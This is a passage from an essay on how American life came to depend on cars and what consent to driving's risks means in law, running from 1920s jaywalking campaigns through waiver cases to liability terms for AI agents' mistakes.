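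Explanations like Bottles's work best for farms, where a family's car took little away from neighbours without one. In a crowded city, a buyer's car also took up street space and put everyone else there at greater risk. The sale is good evidence that the buyer wanted a car, but not that pedestrians agreed to make way for it.

### How pedestrians lost the street

In 1920, according to Norton, most city people regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played there, and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. The law mostly favored them. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour. Most judges refused to confine pedestrians to crosswalks, and juries usually made the motorist pay. But drivers had the physical advantage, and traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s. About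 three in four of those who died in cities were pedestrians.

In 1923 Cincinnati voted on a local law that would have required every car to carry a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Some 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, had signed petitions for it. The local motor trade ran a large and well-funded campaign against the law, and it lost by seven to one. This was probably the most direct say that people without cars had in this history, and many of them must have voted no. If they cast half the votes, including every vote in favour, three quarters of them still voted against it. But people could reject speed governors without agreeing to give up the street to cars.

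The petition frightened the industry, whose members called themselves "motordom", into trying to change what people thought a street was for. The word "jaywalker" was useful to them. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city, but safety campaigns had already begun to apply the insult to anyone who crossed away from the corner. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards to tell offenders they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Some people resisted, and a safety expert in Kansas City reported that women had used their parasols on policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway.

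Manufacturers also tried to change newspaper coverage, which had tended to blame drivers. Their trade association, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, gave reporters blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, assigned blame, and sent statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. In November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate complained that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles using the word in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

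Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law. Automotive groups dominated a traffic commission there, and its president was a Studebaker sales manager. The commission hired Miller McClintock, a young Harvard researcher, to draft an ordinance that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey signals. The elected city council passed it, and it took effect in January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations broadcast nightly talks about the new rules. At first, instead of fining offenders, the police mostly whistled at them so that passers-by would laugh. Cities across the country copied the code.

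Streetcar companies had seats on the commission, but pedestrians had no organisation of comparable strength. The ordinance did give pedestrians one right, which was to stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal. To use it, they had to step in front of a moving car. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody had been hurt using this right, because "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop.

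Norton shows clearly what the industry intended and how it went about it. The campaign's effect is harder to judge, because fear was already keeping people out of the road and parents would have called their children in anyway. The campaign mattered most in deciding whether drivers or pedestrians had to change. In 1920 many people thought the way to reduce deaths was to slow the cars down, but by 1930 most agreed, sometimes grudgingly, that pedestrians should keep out of the way.

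### Zoning, parking and highway money

While pedestrians were losing their place in the street, local governments began moving their destinations farther away through zoning, which divides a town into districts and limits what people may build in each. New York adopted a citywide code in 1916, and in 1926 the Supreme Court upheld the zoning of Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, against a challenge from a landowner who wanted to sell to industry. Many places later reserved large areas only for detached houses. Nobody could then open a grocery or build an apartment block there, so residents had to travel farther for milk, and too few people lived near any one stop to fill a bus.

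Most supporters of zoning wanted to keep factories away from homes and protect property values, and often to keep out poorer or Black families. Most were not trying to sell cars. Elected councils made the zoning decisions, and residents without cars could vote in council elections. But zoning kept flats out of the suburb, so people who might have rented one there lived and voted elsewhere.

Minimum parking rules came next. Columbus, Ohio, began requiring parking spaces at new apartment buildings in 1923, and most cities adopted similar rules after the Second World War. The planner Donald Shoup, a longtime critic of these rules, showed that planners often based the requirements on peak use at suburban sites where parking was free and transit scarce, or copied them from a neighbouring city. The rules spread buildings apart and made people pay for parking whether or not they used it. If a required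 space adds $200 a month to the cost of providing a flat, a tenant without a car may pay that $200 too. Few tenants would have known there was a charge to object to, because it never appeared on a bill.

Highway finance was a national decision. Oregon introduced the first state tax on petrol in 1919, and within about a decade every state had one, with many reserving the money for roads. In 1956 Congress created the Highway Trust Fund, which put federal fuel taxes into roads, and agreed to pay 90 percent of the cost of the interstate highways. The Senate passed the final bill by 89 votes to 1, and it seemed fair that drivers should pay for roads. Transit had no comparable federal money until the 1960s. In 1956, a city could expect the federal government to pay $90 million towards a $100 million urban interstate, but nothing towards a streetcar line that cost the same.

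People without cars had the right to vote in congressional elections, though many Black Southerners were prevented from using it. People whose homes stood in the path of new highways lost the most. Interstate construction displaced more than a million people, and highway departments often chose routes through poor and Black neighbourhoods. The departments held public hearings, but residents could not veto a route. Organised protests, known as freeway revolts, stopped some urban highways in the 1960s and 1970s.

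Federal mortgage policy also encouraged people to live where they would need cars. Mattioli and colleagues recount that, from the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration favoured spacious single-family houses in the suburbs over housing in city centres. George Gonzalez, whom they cite, argues that this began as a way to stimulate the economy in the Depression, because suburban families would need cars and appliances as well as houses. A young couple who moved to the suburbs in 1950 were therefore responding to a price the government had helped to set. They may well have wanted a garden, but their choice does not show where they would have lived if a mortgage on a city flat had been as easy to get.

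### The decline of transit

American transit carried about 23 billion passengers in 1946 and fewer than 7 billion in 1972. One well-known explanation for the decline is a conspiracy. From the 1930s, National City Lines, a company with investment from General Motors, Firestone, Standard Oil of California and other suppliers, bought transit systems in dozens of cities and replaced their streetcars with buses. In 1949 a federal jury convicted it and its backers of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to those systems. General Motors paid a $5,000 fine. In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for a Senate subcommittee, argued that General Motors had set out to destroy the streetcar so that it could sell more vehicles.

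The jury convicted the defendants but acquitted them of conspiring to monopolise the transit business itself. Streetcars were also in trouble before National City Lines existed. Many streetcar companies held franchises that fixed the fare at five cents, while prices overall doubled between 1914 and 1920. They also had to pay for paving between their tracks, which drivers then used for free, blocking the streetcars. According to Mattioli and colleagues, many Americans saw the companies as abusive monopolists, and progressive politicians in the 1920s and 1930s promoted buses as a weapon against them. Streetcars also vanished from cities that National City Lines never controlled. In Washington, Congress required their replacement as a condition of the transit franchise it granted in 1956. London and Paris scrapped their trams too. The conspirators probably sped up the decline of streetcars in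 some cities, but most American streetcars would have disappeared without them.

Several parties therefore share responsibility. Regulators held down fares, companies closed lines that lost money, and passengers who could afford a car left. Those who could not afford one might complain at a hearing, but each passenger who left weakened their case for keeping the line open.

### How a wider road can slow everyone down

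The loss of transit passengers can also make everyone's journey longer, including drivers'. Transport economists call this the Downs-Thomson paradox. *The Downs–Thomson Paradox with responsive transit service* (Zhang, Yang and Liu, 2014) traces it to work by Anthony Downs in 1962 and J. M. Thomson in 1977.

An invented example shows how it works. Every morning 10,000 people travel from a suburb to the city centre, and q of them drive. Their journey times in minutes are:

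Driving = 10 + 20 × q ÷ K

Bus = 20 + 50,000 ÷ (10,000 − q)

K is the capacity of the road. Driving gets slower as more people drive. The bus has its own lane, so traffic doesn't delay it, but bus trips take longer as fewer people ride, because the operator runs fewer buses and passengers wait longer. At a capacity of 5,000, half the travellers drive and half take the bus, and every trip takes 30 minutes, so nobody can save time by switching.

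The city then widens the road to a capacity of 6,000. At first driving takes less than 27 minutes, so some bus passengers switch, and the times change as follows:

| People driving | Minutes by car | Minutes by bus |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| 6,000 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| 8,000 | 36.7 | 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 43.3 | no service |

Once 1,000 people have switched, driving takes 30 minutes again, but the bus has also become slower, so more people leave it. Driving is always at least two and a half minutes faster, so people keep switching until everyone drives and the bus is gone. Widening the road has made every trip about 13 minutes longer.

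Each traveller correctly chose the faster option available that morning. But nobody offered them a choice between a 30-minute trip with a bus and a 43-minute trip without one, so we can't infer from their behaviour that they preferred the 43-minute trip.

Narrowing the road again would not undo the damage. With a capacity of 5,000 and everyone driving, the trip would take 50 minutes, but one person who wanted to take the bus would find no service worth waiting for. More than 2,500 people would have to return to the bus together before it became quicker than driving. Others would then follow until half of all travelers were riding again. An individual cannot arrange this, but a city could by temporarily running frequent buses at a loss.

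The result depends on the road's capacity and on the bus operator. A road with twice the original capacity would let everyone drive in 30 minutes, and a still larger one would leave them all better off, ignoring the cost and the people who cannot drive. If a subsidy kept the bus trip at 30 minutes no matter how few people rode, widening the road to a capacity of 6,000 would draw another 1,000 people into cars, and everyone's trip would still take 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues study how the paradox varies with whether the operator aims to make a profit or only to break even, and whether it adjusts fares, frequency or both.

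Researchers have reproduced the effect in the laboratory. In Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche's experiment, reported in *Public Transit Capacity and Users' Choice*, an operator first chose how much transit to provide, and travellers then chose between transit and the road. Adding road capacity made travel more costly overall, as the theory predicts. Such experiments show that people respond to the incentives in this way, but not how many real highways created those incentives. The example also assumes that everyone keeps making the same trip, whereas many commuters moved house or changed jobs when a highway opened.

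### What happened to households without cars

Planning researchers David King, Michael Smart and Michael Manville measured the growing financial disadvantage of Americans without cars in *The Poverty of the Carless* (2019), and summarised their results in Transfers Magazine's *The Necessity of Cars*. Adjusted for inflation, the median income of families with a car rose from $55,000 in 1969 to $62,000 in 2013, while that of families without one fell from $26,000 to $17,000. Between 1960 and 2014 the national poverty rate fell from 24 to 14 percent, while the rate among households without cars rose from 42 to 44 percent.

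These figures do not show that going without a car made anyone poorer. People with low incomes are less able to buy cars, and the makeup of the carless group changed over time. If the better-off half of carless households buy cars, the median income of those still without one falls even though nobody earns less. In 1955 a quarter of middle-class households had no car, but by 2013 hardly any went without. This sorting must explain part of the decline in carless households' incomes, but it is also a sign that most people who could afford a car no longer thought it sensible to do without one.

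New York has changed less for the car than any other large American city, so King, Smart and Manville used it to separate the effect of people's surroundings from the effect of their income. Between 1960 and 2014, the median income of carless households rose 12 percent in New York and fell 14 percent in Los Angeles. By 2014 it was $36,600 in New York, more than twice the $15,400 in Los Angeles.

New York differs from Los Angeles in many other ways, so the researchers also compared Staten Island with Manhattan. Both have the same city government, climate and labour market, but Staten Island has more parking and detached houses and no subway connection to the other boroughs. The median income of Staten Island households with cars rose by 65 percent over the same period, while that of households without cars fell by 41 percent. In Manhattan, the income of carless households more than doubled.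 The pattern held when the researchers controlled for many other factors. Sorting could still explain some of it, since wealthy people who dislike driving can move to Manhattan and seldom have a reason to choose Staten Island. But the comparison strongly suggests that the surroundings had some effect.

Buying a car does not always solve the problem for a poor household. Transport researchers call it "forced car ownership" when a household keeps a car it can barely afford because it cannot manage without one. The share of poor American households with a car rose from just under 60 percent in 1960 to just over 80 percent in 2014. Cars became much safer and more reliable, but their average selling price, adjusted for inflation, rose slightly, from about $23,000 in 1967 to $26,000 in 2014. The 2014 price was a year and a half's income for the median household without a car. Poor families usually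 buy used cars, which cost less but are more likely to need repairs. According to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the poorest fifth of households spent about 30 percent of their after-tax income on transport in 2022, compared with about 12 percent for the richest fifth.

Those shares exaggerate the hardship of some people, such as retired couples who live partly on savings. Not every poor car owner feels forced to have a car, either. Some would want one wherever they lived, just as Olsaretti's Wendy would have stayed in her city even without the fence. In the ownership figures, they look the same as a cleaner who drives to a night shift because the last bus leaves at nine, and who would gladly stop paying for a car if the buses ran later.

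King, Smart and Manville want more places where people can manage without a car, but because these take decades to build, they would help poor families buy and keep one in the meantime, which is an unusual position among planners. Critics object that this would take passengers from struggling bus systems. The three reply that "low-income people do not owe society a viable transit system". That is persuasive as a matter of fairness, because wealthier people have been leaving the buses for a century without needing anyone's permission. But service would get worse for people who still ride the bus, including those too young, old or disabled to drive. Helping people pay for an unavoidable technology eases their burden, but it can also make the technology harder to refuse.

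### Radical monopoly and the driver's true speed

These households were living under what the social critic Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, called a *radical monopoly*. This exists when an industrial product becomes "the dominant means of satisfying needs that formerly occasioned a personal response". People once got around by walking, but when motor traffic reshapes the landscape, they may no longer be able to reach work or a doctor on foot, even though they can still walk. An ordinary monopoly, such as Ford capturing the whole car market, would take away only their choice of brand, whereas a radical monopoly can exist however many car makers compete.

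Illich argues that this happens in two stages. Society first rearranges itself to benefit people with faster vehicles, and then everyone else has to use at least a minimum amount of transport to live there. Ambulances, for example, make it practical to put clinics farther away than a parent can carry a sick child. Illich didn't see buses and trains as a solution, because he objected to speed itself and thought traffic faster than about 15 miles an hour did more harm than good. Few transport researchers would agree with him on that. A New Yorker who takes the subway depends on a machine but can manage without owning a car.

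Illich also calculated how fast a car really goes. The typical American man, he wrote, devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. This included driving, sitting in traffic and looking for parking, and also the hours he worked to pay for the car, fuel, insurance, tolls and fines. In return he travelled 7,500 miles:

7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours = 4.7 miles per hour

That is a brisk walking pace. Illich added that people in countries without a transport industry walked at about the same speed and spent 3 to 8 percent of their society's time on travel, compared with 28 percent in the United States.

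The essay does not break down the 1,600 hours, and the total seems too high. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the driving would take 300 hours. That leaves 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work, for parking, earning the money to pay for the car and everything else, which seems too much for an ordinary car. If the true total was 800 hours, the speed would be 9.4 miles an hour, about the pace of a leisurely cyclist. The method also counts hours of work as lost, although the driver may have enjoyed his job or needed the car to get a better-paid one. Still, it is reasonable to count the time people work to pay for a machine, and doing so explains why faster travel need not give them more free time. In a car-dependent city, drivers also use much of their extra speed to cover distances that earlier generations did not have to walk.

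### Why the arrangement lasts

Mattioli and colleagues identify five parts of a system that together sustain car dependence: the car industry, roads and parking, spread-out land use, weak public transport, and a culture built around driving. A car factory costs so much that it must run at about 85 percent of capacity to break even, so manufacturers need to keep sales high. They employ so many people in a few places that governments rescue them in recessions, often without any lobbying. Politicians justify new roads in good times by saying that economic growth brings more traffic, and in bad times by saying that construction will bring growth.

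Individual households also get locked in. A car is expensive to buy, but each extra trip costs comparatively little. Once a family owns one, a bus fare looks expensive beside the petrol, although relying on the bus would be far cheaper than owning the car. Families are also more likely to acquire a car when their circumstances change than to give it up when the change is reversed. Alan Walks, whose work Mattioli and colleagues discuss, argues that moving to a suburb can change people's politics as well, making them more willing to vote for roads and against transit subsidies. If he is right, even a fair vote held after the move to the suburbs would partly reflect how the move had changed voters' views.

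This review covers many countries and periods, with examples chosen to build a general picture. It explains well how the parts could reinforce one another but does not measure how much each contributed. That information would matter to a city with money for only one remedy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge driving by special standards. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, gave 2,157 British adults either statements about driving or matching statements with a few words changed. Seventy-five percent agreed that people should not smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 percent agreed when the statement was about driving. Because the researchers assigned the statements at random, the gap comes from the wording. They use "motonormativity" to mean an unconscious bias that leads people to excuse harm from cars that they would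 condemn from another source.

The gap may not be a bias. A consistent person could find exhaust fumes and tobacco smoke equally unpleasant and still give different answers, because a smoker can step outside, while a plumber delivering a boiler needs a vehicle. But that explanation weakens the case for treating tolerance as consent. If people put up with fumes because they see no practical way to live without cars, they might stop tolerating the fumes if better alternatives appeared.

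### What people have managed to reverse

Danish cities were also coming to depend on cars in the 1960s. Cycling in Copenhagen had fallen sharply as families bought cars, and the city was planning urban motorways. The 1973 oil crisis led the government to ban Sunday driving temporarily, and in the following years thousands of cyclists demonstrated for safer streets. The city dropped most of these plans and built a network of cycle tracks separated from traffic by a kerb, often on space taken from cars. The state also charged a registration tax that for decades more than doubled the price of many new cars. By 2018, people made about half of all trips to work or study in Copenhagen by bicycle.

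Copenhagen had advantages that Houston lacks. It is flat and compact, it had kept some of its older cycle tracks, and many residents had never stopped cycling. Denmark changed course while most destinations were still within cycling distance, so it mainly had to make the streets safe again rather than bring homes and jobs back together. Even so, Danish car ownership has continued to grow, as it has in most societies, according to LSE's *Overcoming urban car dependence*.

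American cities have begun to reduce dependence on cars by dropping the minimum number of parking spaces they require in new developments. Buffalo abolished its minimums in 2017, Minneapolis did so in 2021, and in 2023 Austin became the largest American city to do the same. California ended most minimums near major transit stops from the start of 2023. Developers can still build parking but may decide how much, so a tenant without a car can look for a flat that doesn't include the price of a space. In 2024 California also forbade employers to require a driving licence unless they reasonably expect the job to involve driving and no other form of transport would be comparable in time or cost.

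In *Minus Minimums* (2021), Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler examined 36 large developments in Buffalo after the city repealed its minimum parking requirements. Forty-seven percent had fewer parking spaces than the old rules would have required. Projects that combined homes with shops or offices provided 53 percent fewer spaces than the old minimum, which suggests that the law had been forcing developers to build parking they did not think their customers needed. But single-use projects, taken together, still provided more parking than the old minimum. Most of their tenants and customers were still going to arrive by car.

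## What the law did with drivers' consent

Most Americans will go on needing cars for decades, whatever their cities do about parking. They sign a contract to get a car, and they know at least roughly what risks they run by driving it. Judges have had to decide how much this acceptance should count against someone who is later hurt. They gave less weight to what buyers had signed once cars had become a necessity, but in other cases they treated drivers as having made agreements they never made.

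### The Henningsens' Plymouth

The best-known decision on what buyers sign is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960). In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth as a Mother's Day present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, when the car had gone 468 miles, she was driving at just over 20 miles an hour on a smooth highway and heard a loud noise near the hood. The steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car veered right and hit a brick wall. The crash damaged the front so badly that nobody could tell which part had failed.

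Claus had signed a one-page order form with a statement near the bottom, in six-point type, that he had read the back of the page and agreed to it. He hadn't read the back, and nobody at the dealership had mentioned it. Its 65 lines included a warranty from the manufacturer, Chrysler. For 90 days or 4,000 miles, Chrysler would replace any part that the owner sent to the factory at his own expense, if Chrysler was satisfied that it was defective. This promise took the place of all other warranties and liabilities.

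Without that clause, the Henningsens would have had an implied warranty of merchantability. This is a guarantee that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and the law adds it to a sale whether or not the seller offers it. A buyer hurt by a breach can recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. The Henningsens needed the warranty because the trial judge had dismissed their negligence claims for lack of evidence. Chrysler replied that the form had removed the warranty, and that in any case it had sold the car to the dealer and had no contract with either of the Henningsens.

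The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the Henningsens on both points and upheld the jury's verdict. Part of its reasoning was that even a buyer who studied the clause would probably have taken it for a promise about repairs, since it did not mention injuries. But the court also held that the disclaimer was void no matter how clearly the dealer had pointed it out. The judges wrote that no buyer could bargain over it and that "he must take it to buy an automobile". The Henningsens had also considered a Ford and a Chevrolet, but those would have come with the same warranty, because the manufacturers' trade association had written one for all its members. Three of those members, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, built 93.5 percent of American passenger cars in 1958.

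The judges also relied on the car's place in ordinary life. They wrote that it was a convenience for most people and that "for a multitude of other persons it is a necessity". Because manufacturers did not compete on warranties, buyers who needed a car could neither find better terms elsewhere nor go without one.

The New Jersey judges considered the position of car buyers in general, not whether the Henningsens themselves needed a Plymouth. By Olsaretti's test, Claus probably bought the Plymouth voluntarily, as a Mother's Day present, but a court that applied the test would have to examine each buyer's reasons. The general position of buyers is easier to establish, and relying on it gives people who would happily have gone without a car the same protection as those who needed one.

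The judges also left the sale in force. Claus still had to pay for the car, but he was not bound by the clause that transferred the risk of a defect to his family. This was a bold reading of New Jersey's sales statute, which allowed the parties to change a warranty by agreement. The judges reasoned that the legislature must have had in mind agreements between parties of roughly equal strength. As a result, a buyer who would gladly give up the protection for a lower price cannot do so.

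According to the New Jersey Courts' history of product liability, before the ruling an injured consumer could seldom prove negligence in a distant factory, and a warranty protected only the product's buyer. The decision extended the warranty to the buyer's family and to anyone else using the car with the buyer's consent. It did not decide whether a bystander could claim.

### When a waiver does not count

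Three years later, in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court set out more general reasons for refusing to enforce a waiver. In 1956 Hugo Tunkl entered a charitable research hospital in Los Angeles and signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. A jury nevertheless found that he knew, or should have known, what the release meant, so the court had to decide whether a release could be invalid even if the patient understood it.

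They held that it could if the contract affected the public interest, and they listed the usual signs of such a contract:

1. The business is of a type generally thought suitable for public regulation.
2. It provides a service of great importance to the public, which is often a practical necessity for some people.
3. It offers the service to anyone who seeks it, or to anyone who meets set standards.
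4. Because the service is essential, the business has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
5. It uses a standard contract and does not let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
6. The customer's person or property comes under the control of the business, at the risk of its carelessness.

A contract needs only some of these features, and the hospital's had all six. The California Supreme Court wrote that the customer in such a case faces "a compulsory assumption of the risk of another's negligence". The judges did not object to people taking on risks in private, voluntary deals. In 1895 the court had enforced a clause that protected a railroad from fire damage claims by a tenant who had built a warehouse beside its depot, because the two had dealt as equals. California courts have since enforced many waivers for recreation, such as parachute jumping, which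 people can easily do without.

The hospital objected that claims would divert money from research. The judges answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would take into account that the treatment was experimental. That answer works for a duty to be careful, but it would not have worked for the warranty in *Henningsen*, which required Chrysler to pay however careful it had been.

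### Knowing about a danger without choosing it

Even if a person has signed nothing, the defendant may argue that she knew about a danger and faced it voluntarily, so she cannot sue over it. This defence is called assumption of risk. For instance, a spectator who sits near the field at a baseball game accepts the chance of being hit by a ball.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Rush v. Commercial Realty Co* (1929) shows where this defence fails. Mrs. Rush and her husband rented one of two adjoining houses that shared an outdoor privy, which the landlord maintained. By her account, the privy floor gave way and she fell about nine feet into the pit. She testified that the floor had been in bad condition, so she had at least some idea of the danger. But the court held that she "had no choice, when impelled by the calls of nature", and that this was hardly the assumption of a risk.

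The tenant did have a choice, since she could have knocked on another door, but the judges said she was not required to leave the premises and go elsewhere. They were asking whether she had an alternative that the landlord could reasonably expect her to use, which is close to Colburn's test of an acceptable option. The same reasoning applies to a commuter who knows that a road is badly maintained but has no other way to get to work.

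Whether Mrs. Rush had been careless to step on that part of the floor was a separate question, which the judges left to the jury. A person can be careless in how she faces a danger even when she has no real choice about facing it. A driver who needs her car to get to work has not agreed to be hit by a drunk driver, but she is still responsible for watching the road.

### Driving as agreement

At a time when some judges were discounting signed agreements, others treated people as having agreed without signing anything. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927) arose after Hess, a Pennsylvania driver, struck and injured Pawloski on a Massachusetts highway. Courts then could not ordinarily summon a person who lived in another state, so an injured man might have had to sue in the driver's home state. Massachusetts had avoided this problem with a statute that treated any visitor who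 drove on its roads as having appointed a state official, the registrar, to accept legal papers for him in any lawsuit over an accident. The person suing also had to send the driver a copy by registered mail and obtain his receipt.

Hess had appointed nobody, but the justices upheld the law unanimously. They reasoned that since a state could already turn away visiting drivers until they signed a formal appointment, it could also treat driving as equivalent to signing. The justices saw no substantial difference between the two.

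The difference matters a great deal for consent. If Massachusetts had stopped Hess at the border with a form, he would have learned of the condition and could have turned back. Like Hume's foreign settler, he had chosen to enter the state, but the justices did not ask whether he had heard of the statute. Even if he had openly refused to appoint the registrar, driving would still have counted as an appointment. Massachusetts had a rule that drivers must answer for accidents in the state where they happen. The rule was fair and helped the injured, but it did not depend on anything Hess had agreed to.

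States later used the same device against drunk driving. Breath tests need the driver's cooperation, and in 1953 New York became the first state to make that cooperation a condition of using the roads. All fifty states now have such "implied consent" laws. A driver arrested on suspicion of drunk driving can usually still refuse the test, but typically loses his licence for doing so.

This is a little closer to consent, because refusal changes what happens. In 2011 about a fifth of drivers refused, according to figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016). Some had good reason to, because a high reading or a repeat conviction could bring a heavier penalty than refusing. The burden of refusal also depends on where a person lives, since losing a licence is a nuisance in Manhattan but can mean losing a job in rural North Dakota.

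Some states also made refusal a crime, and *Birchfield* combined the cases of three drivers who had faced this threat. Danny Birchfield had driven into a ditch in North Dakota and refused a blood test. William Bernard had refused a breath test in Minnesota. Steve Beylund had let a nurse draw his blood after an officer told him that refusing was a crime. The justices reversed Birchfield's conviction, writing that there "must be a limit" to what motorists are deemed to accept by driving. They upheld Bernard's prosecution on the ground that police may test the breath of anyone they have lawfully arrested for drunk driving, because the test is brief and barely intrusive. This reasoning did not depend on implied consent.

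So the supposed agreement made no difference to Bernard or Birchfield. Bernard had to take the breath test whether or not driving counted as consent, and Birchfield could refuse the blood test even though his state's law treated him as having agreed to it. In Beylund's case, the justices told the state court to reconsider whether his consent had been voluntary, since the officer had given him partly inaccurate information. There would have been little point in asking this if driving already counted as valid consent. The justices left in place the civil penalties for refusal, such as losing a licence.

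Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the idea in *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, a case about a driver who was unconscious and could not have agreed to anything. Police had arrested Gerald Mitchell, who was very drunk, and taken him to a hospital. An officer read him the official notice of his right to refuse a blood test while he was unconscious. When Mitchell did not respond, the officer had staff draw his blood. Wisconsin law presumes that an unconscious driver has not withdrawn his consent. Law360 reported that the controlling opinion in the state's supreme court held that the statute supplied "actual" consent.

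The four justices who joined the main opinion in Washington avoided that theory. They wrote that the Court's decisions had never rested on the idea that such laws "create actual consent to all the searches they authorize". They relied instead on the emergency, since alcohol was leaving Mitchell's blood and he needed medical care. Justice Gorsuch complained in a dissent that the Court had agreed to decide whether Wisconsin drivers impliedly consent and then had not done so (Howe, 2019, *Court upholds warrantless blood tests for unconscious drunk-driving suspects*).

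"Implied consent" is therefore mostly a name for rules that come with driving. The name is somewhat accurate for a visitor who knows the rules and could stay away, but much less so for a resident who must drive to work, so the rules need a defence other than consent.

### Rules that did not depend on agreement

Judges and legislators have usually defended implied-consent laws on the ground that driving is dangerous. In *Hess*, the justices observed that cars threaten people and property even when driven skilfully. In *Birchfield*, the Court noted that deaths from drunk driving averaged 25,000 a year in the early 1980s and had fallen below 10,000 by 2014, as states toughened their laws. Other changes may have contributed to the fall. Still, such evidence can justify a rule to someone who never accepted it, which a claim of implied consent cannot do.

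Legislators also tried to make driving safer through licensing, insurance and car standards. Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903, at first with little testing, and by the mid-1950s every state required a licence. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927. Nearly every state now requires it, but the minimum coverage is often only $25,000 for each injured person, which a few days in hospital can use up.

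New Jersey already required inspections and certain safety devices when the Henningsens sued. In 1966 Congress authorised national safety standards for new vehicles. The first standards, most of which took effect in 1968, included rules for brakes, seat belts, windscreens and steering columns. Manufacturers must meet these standards even if a customer would prefer a cheaper car without them, and customers benefit without having to read or understand anything. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three quarters, although better roads and emergency medicine also contributed.

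Pedestrians needed such rules even more than drivers did, because they had no contract through which to negotiate protection. A driver's brakes and driving test protect pedestrians too, and the driver's insurance may pay their hospital bills. But many federal standards protect only the people inside the car. American pedestrian deaths rose by about 80 percent between 2009 and 2022, so replacing consent with regulation does not guarantee equal attention to people who never chose the risk.

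### Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake

Companies that sell AI agents also use standard contracts that leave most losses with the user. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, states in its consumer terms that users are responsible for "all Actions" the service takes on their behalf. It also warns, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended".

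In September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added terms for its autonomous agents, called Dots. According to ConductAtlas's summary, users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do, and they are liable for the agents' transactions. The terms of a third developer, xAI, also put use at the customer's risk and cap the company's liability, according to an April 2026 comparison by Loyal Agents, a project that studies what agent providers owe their users.

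Suppose a traveller has paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year, and her agent buys a $3,000 non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms cap damages at the greater of $100 and what she paid in the past 12 months. Her cap would be $240, so even if she proved the company was at fault, she would bear at least $2,760 of the loss. A free user could recover no more than $100, and ConductAtlas describes a similar limit for Anthropic's free users. Consumer law in some places may override these caps.

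Agency law already governs people who act on behalf of others. A principal who authorises an agent to deal with third parties is bound by the deals he makes within that authority. In return, the agent owes her loyalty and reasonable care, and she can claim compensation if he fails in either. Under the AI companies' terms, the traveller has a principal's burdens with little of the protection. She must pay for the ticket, but she cannot sue the software, and the company that made it has limited how much it will pay.

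Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, disagree with legal scholars who want to treat AI agents much as the law treats human ones. They argue that because AI agents are software, incentives and penalties don't work on them as they do on people, so agency law is more useful as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Much of the prevention would happen in APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. For example, an airline's API can refuse a booking that lacks proper authorisation, whatever the agent attempts. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to follow a duty of loyalty, which they find missing from current computer science. An agent trained in this way should not pick a hotel because the hotel pays its developer a commission. They would also have agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

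These measures could prevent many losses, but not all. An API that blocks purchases above $500 will still let through a $400 ticket to the wrong city. Who pays for that ticket currently depends largely on whose software made the mistake. Desai and Riedl mention that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger in 2024 after its chatbot promised him a price the airline did not want to offer. If the passenger's own agent had misread the airline's offer, he would probably have borne the loss.

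Several of the *Tunkl* factors weigh against the providers' terms. The companies offer agents to nearly anyone who meets their conditions, on standard contracts that users cannot negotiate. The user also places her correspondence and money under the agent's control, although, unlike a sedated patient, she sets limits on that control. Agents also do work that legislators have long regulated. The California judges cited earlier decisions striking down waivers used by a telegraph company and a bank, and an agent that sends messages and makes payments does some of the work of both.

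The providers' best answer is that few people need an agent. Desai and Riedl cite a report that only 2 percent of households pay for generative AI, compared with 25 percent for streaming. Many more use free versions, but most of what people do with an assistant doesn't require it to act for them. A customer who dislikes the terms can still book her own flight. This also weakens the providers' bargaining advantage, which under *Tunkl* has to come from the essential nature of the service. A California court might well enforce the terms against most users today. It would have more reason to hesitate over a disabled user who cannot manage the booking website alone, because the service need only be a practical necessity for some people.

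Such a case may never reach a court, because OpenAI's terms require users to arbitrate disputes privately and individually unless they opt out within 30 days. The Henningsens' case went to a jury and led to a published opinion that other injured drivers could cite.

### Whether to wait until agents are necessary

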